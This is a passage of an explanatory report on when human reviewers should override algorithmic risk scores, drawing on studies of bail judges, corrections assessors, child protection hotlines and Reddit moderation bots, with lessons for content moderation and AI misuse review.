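As in the sales example, a reviewer who averages her own estimate with the score can make the wrong decision whether or not she has new evidence. Suppose the removal threshold is 0.80 and a post scores 0.86. The reviewer has learned nothing new from the thread but feels that the post is only 60% likely to be harmful. Averaging gives 0.73, so she overrides the score and leaves the post up without a good reason. Another post scores 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and the thread contains evidence that is 50 times as likely if the post is harmless as if it is harmful. That evidence lowers the odds of harm to about 2 to 1, a probability of 0.66, so she should leave this post up. Averaging that correct estimate with the score gives 0.83, so she follows the score and removes the post.

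Changing a sales forecast from 600 to 606 can add at most 6 units to the error, whereas lowering a probability from 0.82 to 0.79 reverses the decision about a post if the threshold for removal is 0.80. Still, a baseless override adds little expected harm when a calibrated score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a wrongful removal counts as four units of harm and a missed violation as one. At a score of 0.82, removing the post causes 0.72 units of expected harm and leaving it up causes 0.82, so a baseless override adds 0.10. At 0.95, it adds 0.75. An organisation that can't ask for a careful reason every time should therefore ask for one when the score is far from the threshold.

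A requirement to give reasons can also discourage good overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a rule that stopped all the overrides based on hunches would add four correct decisions. But each override based on a definite fact adds 0.8 correct decisions on average, so the gain disappears if the extra work deters reviewers from making five of them. This is a serious risk in moderation, where reviewers often have less than a minute per post and can see the decisive fact faster than they can describe it.

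Sales figures also make it much easier to learn which reasons are good. When the company sells 580 units, the forecaster learns that raising the forecast from 600 to 650 added exactly 50 units of error. An audit of one moderation decision shows only whether the auditors agree with it, so a team needs many more cases to learn whether "the thread is a game" is a better reason than "the user seems to be joking".

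Finally, the forecaster can look up a planned price cut, whereas in misuse review the user may have invented the reason, such as a claim to have been hired to test a network. The reviewer should therefore record both the fact and how she checked it.

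## How free overriding turned out in bail courts and hiring

Bail judges in many American courts see a risk score and may override it without giving a reason. Researchers can check the results fairly well, because courts record whether released defendants later miss a hearing or get arrested. Angelova and colleagues did this for a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city.

### One report and a few minutes

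The city has used an algorithm to assess defendants since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, in which 62 judges decided whether to release someone before trial. The algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It calculates them from facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, whatever their other score. In the study, it recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

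The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also contains private information: the defendant's race and gender, a detailed description of the charges, an address and any telephone number. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer added warnings, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore collect most of what each judge knew. A moderator with one screen of information and a minute to decide is in a similar position to these judges.

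Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. The recommendations still influenced them, as release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain, though judges may follow a recommendation either because they believe it or to avoid blame.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

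To separate predictive skill from a mere preference for releasing more or fewer people, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate if it released the same share of defendants, lowest scores first

Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends, and the misconduct rate counts only released defendants. Suppose a judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants and 17% of them commit misconduct. If the rate among the 850 with the lowest scores would have been 14%, her rate is 3 points higher than the algorithm's, which means about 26 more people committing misconduct. If she had followed the algorithm's ranking and changed only the cut-off, the difference would be zero.

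### The outcomes nobody sees

The difficulty is in the 14%, because some of the 850 defendants with the lowest scores will be people the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if she had released them. This is the selective labels problem again. Assuming the best or the worst about detained defendants is of little use here, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98% depending on the assumption.

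Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random, and each judge sees roughly the same mix of people. If one judge released every defendant with a low score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be a fair estimate of the rate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom stricter judges detained.

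No judge has to be that lenient, because the researchers can extrapolate. They plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw a line through the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate where the line reaches 100% release. They repeat this for different score cut-offs. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% if the algorithm released about 85% of defendants, and 14.7% if it released all of them. Many judges already released most low-scoring defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

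### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, a gap equal to 15% of the average rate among released defendants (15.9%). After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Both figures remain in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

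Nearly 70% of the judges also did worse than if they had released defendants at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate, because a random group resembles the whole. The people the judges released had a higher rate than that, so the people they detained must have been less risky on average. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the published figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released.

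That startling implication depends on a small difference between two rates. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate for detained defendants could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20%. The 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance is also wide, from roughly 42% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain.

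The differences between judges partly persisted over time, so luck alone doesn't explain them. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Each additional point by which a judge's misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's in the earlier half predicted, on average, an additional 0.69 points in the later half. But with about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too noisy to show reliably whether that judge beat the algorithm.

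Experience did not predict which judges did well, just as it did not for the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI system. Political affiliation, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict it either. The only significant predictor was a past career in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

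### What the better judges may have known

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups by likely performance to find out what the better judges did differently. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses.

The researchers then built a model of each group that predicted its release decisions from those facts alone, to estimate the results if the judges had applied their own habits mechanically. The estimated misconduct rate was almost the same under both models, and slightly above the algorithm's. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

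Sorting judges by performance guarantees that one group will do better, so the gap between the groups proves nothing by itself. But the two models are similar, which means the gap does not come from how judges used the algorithm's inputs. That leaves private information and inconsistency. Inconsistency would explain why the weaker judges did worse than their model, but not why the better ones did better than theirs, so the better judges probably had useful private information.

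The weaker judges seem to have used private information badly. They were less willing than the better judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, although neither predicted much misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had an added warning from the pretrial officer, both of which did predict misconduct. These habits explain only part of why the weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. A model that also uses the private information in the report accounts for about 1 point of that gap, and much of the rest may be due to inconsistency.

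Shocking cases also affected the weaker judges. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or kidnapping, while on pretrial release, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the drop for the weaker judges was largest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points. The better judges showed no significant change. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, while the fall for white defendants was small enough to be due to chance. Misconduct among released defendants did not measurably decrease, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

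A moderation team could check whether removals rise in the same way after a widely reported attack. Some increase might be justified, because attacks can inspire imitators and so make similar threats more serious. The team would therefore have to check whether the extra removals were right.

Angelova and colleagues also asked judges which factors mattered when they decided whether to require cash bail, and 28 replied. The better judges and the others reported giving similar weight to the algorithm's inputs. But the better judges reported giving less weight to demographic facts, especially race, and more to mental health, drug problems and financial resources. This fits court records, which show that the better judges required cash less often and ordered drug treatment or supervision more often. But the survey was small, and the differences were of borderline statistical significance. The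 report judges received also had no information about defendants' finances, so it is unclear how they acted on that factor.

### Whether the judges had other aims

The objection that judges may have reasons other than risk is weaker here than it would be for sentencing, because bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. But they may not keep strictly to the law, so Angelova and colleagues tested several possibilities:

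- Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.
- Judges might give up some accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them did treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm would have. However, these tended to be the more accurate judges.
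- Judges might favour certain defendants, such as the young. The researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

They also tried other ways of estimating the outcomes of detained defendants. In one, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everyone beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

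None of these checks can detect an aim that varies from person to person, such as sparing a defendant who cares for a sick parent. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with such an aim falls short of her legal mandate but may still judge the risk correctly.

Cash bail is a more serious complication. The study counts defendants as released if they pay and detained if they don't, but the judge who sets the amount does not control whether they can pay it. The weaker judges required cash about 10 percentage points more often than the better ones, and they did especially badly when they required it. Some of their apparent lack of skill may therefore reflect which defendants had money. Moderation does not have this problem, because a decision to remove a post takes effect directly.

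### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The study of 62 judges cannot show whether the algorithm's scores helped them, because all of them saw the scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores help judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation based on them. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests.

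Another way to deal with selective labels is to randomise whether the judge sees the score in each case. The cases with and without the score should then contain the same share of defendants who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 20 more of these defendants per 1,000 cases when shown the score, the judge must be requiring cash bail from 20 fewer of them. Researchers can count the extra releases, so they can infer the drop in cash bail without knowing what anyone on cash bail would otherwise have done.

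The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 76% after seeing it. False positives, false negatives and total errors did not change significantly, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new arrest for a violent crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone. No cases in the trial went to the algorithm alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, the algorithm would clearly have required needless cash bail from more people than the judge did. For violent crime, it would also have made significantly more errors in total. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if requiring needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as failing to foresee a missed court date. The judge and the algorithm generally did not differ significantly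 in false negatives, and no weighting of the two errors made the algorithm clearly better.

The researchers also concluded that the judge should follow the algorithm only when the scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. They assumed the worst about outcomes that nobody could observe, so their rule favours the judge.

### Why the two studies can differ

An algorithm beat most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study and lost to a judge in Ben-Michael and colleagues' study, but the two results are not directly comparable. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the algorithm's recommendations as they stood. In Dane County, where the second study took place, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge, without seeing the score, required it in about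 25%. When misconduct is rare, a harsher rule will usually make more errors even if it ranks people by risk more accurately.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released:

| | Defendants given cash bail | Would-be violent offenders among them | Needless cash bail | Missed offenders | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 20 | 230 | 30 | 260 |
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 360 | 35 | 325 | 15 | 340 |
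| Algorithm with the judge's rate | 250 | 26 | 224 | 24 | 248 |

The algorithm makes far more errors than the judge when it uses its own cut-off, but slightly fewer when its cut-off is set to match the judge's rate. These figures are invented, and the Dane County algorithm may also have ranked people worse than the judge did. The trial's comparison is the right one for a court considering whether to apply the existing recommendations automatically. The cut-offs have to match to test whether judges predict better than the score.

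*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that the trial also involved only one judge. That Wisconsin judge may have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city. The judge also decided at a hearing, and so may have had more private information than judges who decided from a report.

Raji and Liu's main concern is that the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. She may have ignored it to treat all defendants alike, or applied what she learned from it to the other cases. Either habit would make the score's effect look smaller than if she had seen it every time. Raji and Liu support this with theoretical models and simulations, not observations of the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their own results as an illustration because they had data from only about 40% of the trial's cases.

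Whether judges are harsher or more lenient than the algorithm depends heavily on the place. In a second trial, reported in *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) randomised judges' access to the PSA across 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the algorithm. In cases without the score, the PSA would have recommended release without cash bail for 66% of defendants, but judges granted it to only 18%. With the score, they granted it to about 24%.

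The Utah data also give weak evidence that judges noticed signs of risk that the score missed. Among defendants whom the algorithm would have released and whose judges did not see the score, 9.8% of those released without cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post cash. The evidence is weak because defendants with the same recommendation can have different scores, and cash bail may itself change how people behave.

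Imai and colleagues object more broadly that risk scores estimate what a defendant will do if released, not how much cash bail would change that. Some people would get arrested again with or without bail, some only if released without it, and some perhaps only because of it. A moderation classifier has the same limitation. Two users may be equally likely to post another threat, but a suspension might stop one and lead the other to open a new account.

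The findings from the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County are compatible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. Their review found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Exceptions in hiring and medicine

Hiring managers have also been free to override a score. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who more often made exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers overall. Employers have a selective labels problem too, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

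The link between exceptions and poor hires may not be causal, because a manager with few good applicants might make more exceptions and also hire worse people. If the exceptions did cause the poor hires, limiting their number could help. In the bail study, by contrast, the better judges overrode as often as the weaker ones, so a limit would have restrained both groups equally.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine, which concerns written guidelines rather than scores. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

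### Using the same comparisons on a review queue

A platform can assign posts to moderators at random and compare the moderators at the same removal rate, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. It would also have more data, since a moderator may decide 600 posts in a few days, about as many cases as the average judge in the study decided in three and a half years. With enough audited decisions, the platform could identify moderators whose overrides help, which the bail researchers generally could not do for individual judges.

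Account bans at AI companies are closer to pretrial detention than to post removal, because auditors can reread a removed post but nobody can see what a banned user would have done next. If the company assigns accounts to reviewers at random, it could use the more lenient reviewers' decisions to estimate how much misuse follows when an account stays open. But a court learns of a missed hearing automatically, while a company has to detect later misuse. If it uses the same classifier for this, users wrongly scored as safe will look safe afterwards too, and the classifier will seem more accurate than it is. The company would need an independent check on at least a sample of the accounts that stay open.

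## Overrides that needed approval or a recorded reason: corrections and child protection

Unlike the bail judges, staff in corrections and child protection often have to meet a condition before they override a score, such as getting a supervisor's approval or knowing a relevant fact not included in the score. Goodwin's forecasters did better when they had to record a reason for each change, but in corrections such conditions have not been enough to make overrides accurate.

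### Changed risk levels in Ontario and Quebec

Canadian correctional services assess everyone sentenced to prison or probation, often with one of the Level of Service tools. In the version for young people, the assessor marks 42 risk factors as present or absent, in areas such as earlier offences, friends, schooling and attitudes. The total places the young person in one of four risk levels, from low to very high. The assessor can then change the level if she has information the tool does not consider. As written, this policy is close to the stated-reason rule. Overrides were meant to be exceptional, and 2004 guidance on the adult version advised overriding no more than 10% of assessments.

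Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, give examples of suitable reasons for an override. An assessor might lower the risk level of someone who scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated, a case very close to Meehl's broken-leg example. She might raise someone else's level because the tool omits something that drives that person's offending.

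Orton and colleagues then examined assessments of 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes were upward, so they raised the level for about 5,900 people and lowered it for fewer than 400. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones, as measured by the AUC (counting a tie between two people as half). A sample this large can reveal even a small loss of accuracy, so the result does not show that overrides made the tool much less accurate.

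*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that the adult tool predicted reoffending by people convicted of sexual offences fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 for both violent and sexual offences. Overrides lowered the tool's accuracy, most of all for this group, because assessors raised their risk levels too much and relied on characteristics unrelated to risk. Of the sexual offenders, 44.1% committed a new offence of some kind, but only 3.73% committed a new sexual offence. Assessors may have been responding to the severity of a new sexual offence rather than its likelihood.

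Wormith received royalties from sales of the adult tool, so he had a financial interest in results that favour the score over the assessor. In *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, MHS also accepts that overrides reduce accuracy, but it publishes the tool, so it has the same interest.

In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) studied 597 young people in Quebec and found that assessors had changed the tool's risk level in 32.5% of cases, more than three times the recommended maximum. Nearly all the changes were upward, and they did not make the levels more accurate. Assessors were more likely to raise the level for young people with higher scores for criminal history, peers, personality and attitudes, all of which the tool already counts. This pattern looks like double counting, though some assessors may have known a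 new fact that happened to go with a high score.

In an earlier study of 3,646 people assessed with the adult tool, Guay and Parent (2018) found that upward and downward overrides produced different results. This is another reason to count the two separately, since readers can learn almost nothing about the few downward changes from an overall figure for Ontario.

By contrast, Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, found that overrides were rare among 15,744 adults in Quebec and occurred in a few specific combinations of circumstances. They concluded that assessors changed the level when they saw a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how that person needed to be managed. For example, an assessor might agree that someone is unlikely to reoffend but still want closer supervision. She would then be making a management decision rather than a prediction, like the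 retailer's forecasters, who were often setting stock levels.

### Where overrides did no measurable harm

Orton's master's thesis on the Ontario data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), breaks the results down by type of offence. Among non-violent offenders, who made up 43.7% of the sample, risk levels before and after overrides predicted reoffending about equally well. Assessors raised the levels of a far larger share of sexual offenders, so overrides could do less harm to predictions for the non-violent group.

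The thesis also reports that, among violent and sexual offenders, the adjusted levels predicted new sexual offences slightly better than the original ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The adjusted levels predicted all other kinds of reoffending significantly worse. Assessors who raised a sexual offender's level were perhaps thinking only of another sexual offence, whereas the tool predicts offending in general. If so, an agency that cares most about sexual offences would do better to use a tool built to predict them.

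A lower AUC does not by itself prove that overrides did more harm than good. Suppose a tool puts 100 people at medium risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 100 at high risk, of whom 60 reoffend. The AUC is 0.65. Assessors then raise 20 people from medium to high. If 6 of the 20 reoffend, the same rate as in the original medium group, the AUC falls to 0.62. It would rise only if the 20 reoffended at a higher rate than the 45% average for all 200 people, which means more than 9 of them.

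If failing to supervise a reoffender is three times as bad as supervising someone needlessly, the break-even reoffending rate is 25%, so raising those 20 people does slightly more good than harm even though the AUC falls. But as with the 200 posts that scored 0.40, the benefit arises because the threshold was too high, not because of any insight.

### Whether supervision hides good overrides

One could argue in the assessors' defence that a higher risk level brings closer supervision, which may prevent the predicted offence and make a correct override look like a mistake.

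This objection is weakened by the fact that people the tool itself rates as high risk get the same supervision, and in the example 60% of them still reoffend. If the assessors had found 20 people who belonged in that group, about 12 would reoffend despite the supervision, and the AUC would rise. But supervision could hide the assessors' success in spotting a smaller difference in risk. Suppose 10 of the 20 would reoffend under ordinary supervision and only 7 under close supervision. The assessors would have been right that these people were riskier than the rest of the medium group, but the AUC would still fall.

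The results for sexual offences also count against the objection. Assessors raised sexual offenders' levels most often, so if closer supervision were preventing the offences they feared, the adjusted levels should look worst at predicting new sexual offences. Instead, they looked worst at predicting other offences. Time in custody is also an unlikely explanation in the Quebec youth study, because the follow-up for anyone in custody began at release. These findings don't rule out some preventive effect, which an agency could measure by putting a random half of its upward overrides into effect and comparing how many people in each half reoffend.

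### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

From August 2016, staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County saw a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of abuse or neglect. The score combined predictions of whether the authorities would remove a child from home and whether somebody would report the child again. If the removal score for any child in the report was 18 or more, the system flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it without an investigation. They needed no approval to investigate a report with a low score.

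The county later discovered that database queries sometimes returned zero for facts about a family's history, which distorted some scores. A family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most of the resulting errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their main analysis covers 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice. It excludes, for example, allegations that the law requires the county to investigate.

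Staff often disregarded scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have had a flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

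Staff corrected overstated scores less consistently. They dismissed 43% of the reports flagged by mistake, with their supervisors' approval, compared with 34% of all flagged reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that people can catch a machine's errors even when overriding it requires approval.

The same researchers were more cautious about the flag in a later paper with a similar title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared reports whose correct scores were similar, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the worker who took the call. Wrongly flagged reports seemed more likely to be investigated than similar reports without a flag, and less likely to lead to services when investigated. Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, so neither difference was significant by the researchers' standard. But the pattern suggests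 that the approval requirement may have caused some automation bias. This is compatible with their earlier finding, since staff may dismiss mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigate too many families because of the mistaken flags.

Both papers are limited because the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with understated scores turned out to be riskier than correctly scored reports with the same true score, so staff may have reacted to dangers that even a working tool would have missed. Whether an investigation leads to services is also the same agency's judgment, and nobody can observe this outcome for reports that staff dismissed.

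### What the call and the records added

Hotline staff heard the caller's account, which was not an input to the score. They could also open the county's records and see the history that the faulty queries had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the good results. Staff had also learned to read the records before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people trained after its introduction would do as well.

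Nobody has separated the effect of the call from that of the records. The later analysis controlled for the type of allegation and still found that staff noticed understated scores, so they must have used more specific information, which could have come from the caller or the records.

If the records made the difference, staff were acting as a check on software that had failed to read its own inputs, and repairing the software would remove most of the benefit. Staff would still add something after the repair if the call made the difference.

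Staff decisions also produced smaller racial and economic gaps than the score alone would have. The table uses figures from Fogliato and colleagues, who assumed that the score alone would have selected the highest-scoring reports for investigation, at the same overall rate as the staff.

| Share of reports investigated | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
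| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points before and after staff began using the tool, and would have been 15 points under the score alone. Staff followed the score to about the same extent for Black children and others, so the smaller gap came from the other information they used. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the groups may differ in how many children need help. Researchers disagree about the tool's effect. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the same tool reduced racial gaps in investigations and removals.

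### A trial that left the decision to the team

A field experiment in a large Colorado county tested a similar score without requiring approval for overrides. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomised 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from the home. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

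The score summarised past records and did not use the new allegation. It came with no threshold or recommendation, so a team that dismissed a high-scoring report was not strictly overriding anything. The law sometimes required a decision that went against the score. Teams had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history, and a complaint that did not describe abuse or neglect did not qualify for investigation even if the child had a long history. Team decisions had to be unanimous, so no worker could act on a hunch without persuading the others.

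Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams controlled. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The results are encouraging, but the evidence is not overwhelming, and in an earlier abstract they reported a 29% fall in injury admissions.

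The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had it, and in either case high-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones. But with the score, the teams chose different children to investigate. The children whose reports they dismissed had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The teams also wrote more often in their notes about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history when they had the score, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of that history.

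They also estimated whether an Allegheny-style rule for the highest scores would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams dismissed without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, it was about 0.1 above average. Teams that could see the score apparently found most of the endangered children in this group, so compulsory investigations would have added little. The comparison involves few children, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.070).

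The trial gives stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that they outperformed it. Grimon and Mills had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so they estimated the results of such a policy under assumptions that favoured the score. When the assumed benefits of an investigation were realistic, teams with the score still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Following the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. That finding comes from small groups, some with only a few dozen children.

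Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the agency. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors kept their discretion. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the highest-scoring children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county that could show the score only in morning meetings. In those meetings, workers investigated fewer low-risk reports than in the afternoon ones, but the effect was small and faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny and Colorado tools.

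### Why the conditions worked so differently

The four main settings placed quite different demands on staff:

| Setting | Condition for departing from the score | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, adults | Professional judgment, in exceptional cases | Changed 15.4% of levels, almost always upward |
| Quebec, young people | Information that the tool does not consider | Changed 32.5% of levels, almost always upward |
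| Allegheny County | A supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report | Dismissed 34% of flagged reports |
| Colorado county | A unanimous team decision, whatever the score | Investigated at similar rates across scores |

Quebec had the strictest written condition, yet staff there changed the score most freely. A rule that allows overrides only when the score is missing information has little effect if nobody checks whether it is. The Colorado teams had no such rule, but in every case they saw the new allegation, which the score never included.

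The corrections assessors had much less to add, because they had filled in the tool themselves and the score already reflected most of what they had learned about the person. An assessor who has marked a young man's friends as a risk factor and still feels uneasy about them has no new evidence. The accuracy of the scores does not explain the difference, because the Colorado tool's AUC of 0.76 was close to that of the adult corrections tool, although the two tools predict different things.

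Blame probably matters too. An assessor may have to explain herself if she leaves someone at low risk and he attacks somebody, but nobody is likely to find out if she raises his level needlessly. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the same pressure in child protection, where a missed case can end in a child's death and bad publicity. But child protection agencies can investigate only so many families, and in Colorado the overall investigation rate was about the same with or without the score. A team that investigates one family out of caution may have to pass over another. An assessor who raises a risk level in corrections probably sees less effect on other cases.

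Allegheny County's approval rule did not counter this pressure, because it applied only to dismissing high-scoring reports. Staff could investigate any low-scoring family without approval. The rule may have protected some children by preventing hasty dismissals, but it could not prevent needless investigations and, judging by the wrongly flagged reports, may have caused a few.

The studies also measure success differently, which exaggerates the contrast. The corrections studies measure whether overrides made predictions more accurate, while the Colorado trial measures whether children fared better when workers saw a score. Assessors in Ontario might make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though their overrides make its levels less accurate.

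### Which setting a moderation team resembles

A moderator who can read a thread that the classifier has not processed is in a similar position to the Colorado teams. One who fills in a severity checklist that software uses to calculate a score is more like the assessors in Ontario. If she overrides that score, she is probably weighing her own answers a second time.

A moderation classifier could produce faulty scores much like those in Allegheny County if it failed to load an account's history and treated a repeat offender as a new user. A reviewer may notice the error, as the hotline staff did, if she can open the history herself, but almost certainly won't if she sees only the score and a summary from the same faulty query.

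Reviewers on a platform can be blamed for either decision, since users complain about removed posts and the press reports threats that stayed up. In misuse review at an AI company, fear of blame probably pushes reviewers towards banning, because a missed attempt to build a weapon would cause a scandal, while a wrongful ban would usually lead only to a support ticket. If the company followed Allegheny County's rule and required approval only for clearing high-scoring accounts, it would add to that pressure.

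## What is known about reviewers in content moderation and at AI companies

Direct evidence about moderators is weaker than the evidence about judges and social workers, partly because platforms seldom have an outcome to check decisions against. None of the four most relevant studies randomly assigned reviewers to different override rules, and only one observed moderators at work on a live platform.

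### How often Reddit moderators reverse a bot

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, which volunteers moderate with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million removals and approvals from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. Most of these subreddits deal with politics or other controversial subjects. The data cover the five years to November 2022. Many of the bots' decisions came from keyword filters, which are much cruder than a modern classifier.

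Bots took 44% of actions. The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of actions. A bot acted first and a human last in 87% of disputed cases, and 93% of those, or about four in five of all disputes, began with a bot removing a comment and a human then approving it.

The paper does not report what share of bot removals humans reverse. Its published totals imply at most about 235,000 such reversals, compared with 1.9 million bot actions of all kinds. This suggests a rate of around one in eight, but the true rate for removals could be higher or lower. That rate would also be little help in judging the removals that no human looked at, because those count as undisputed.

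The paper also attributes 54% of the actions in disputed cases to cases with no bot involved, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that a bot acted first in more than 90% of disputes. The numbers would fit if 54% were the share of those actions that humans took.

### Why a reversal does not prove a mistake

Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the correct one, and sometimes it obviously was. A filter for racist language removed a harmless joke because its author called himself a "europoor". Another filter, meant to block discussion of transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren". A moderator can correct such errors just by reading the text, without any private information.

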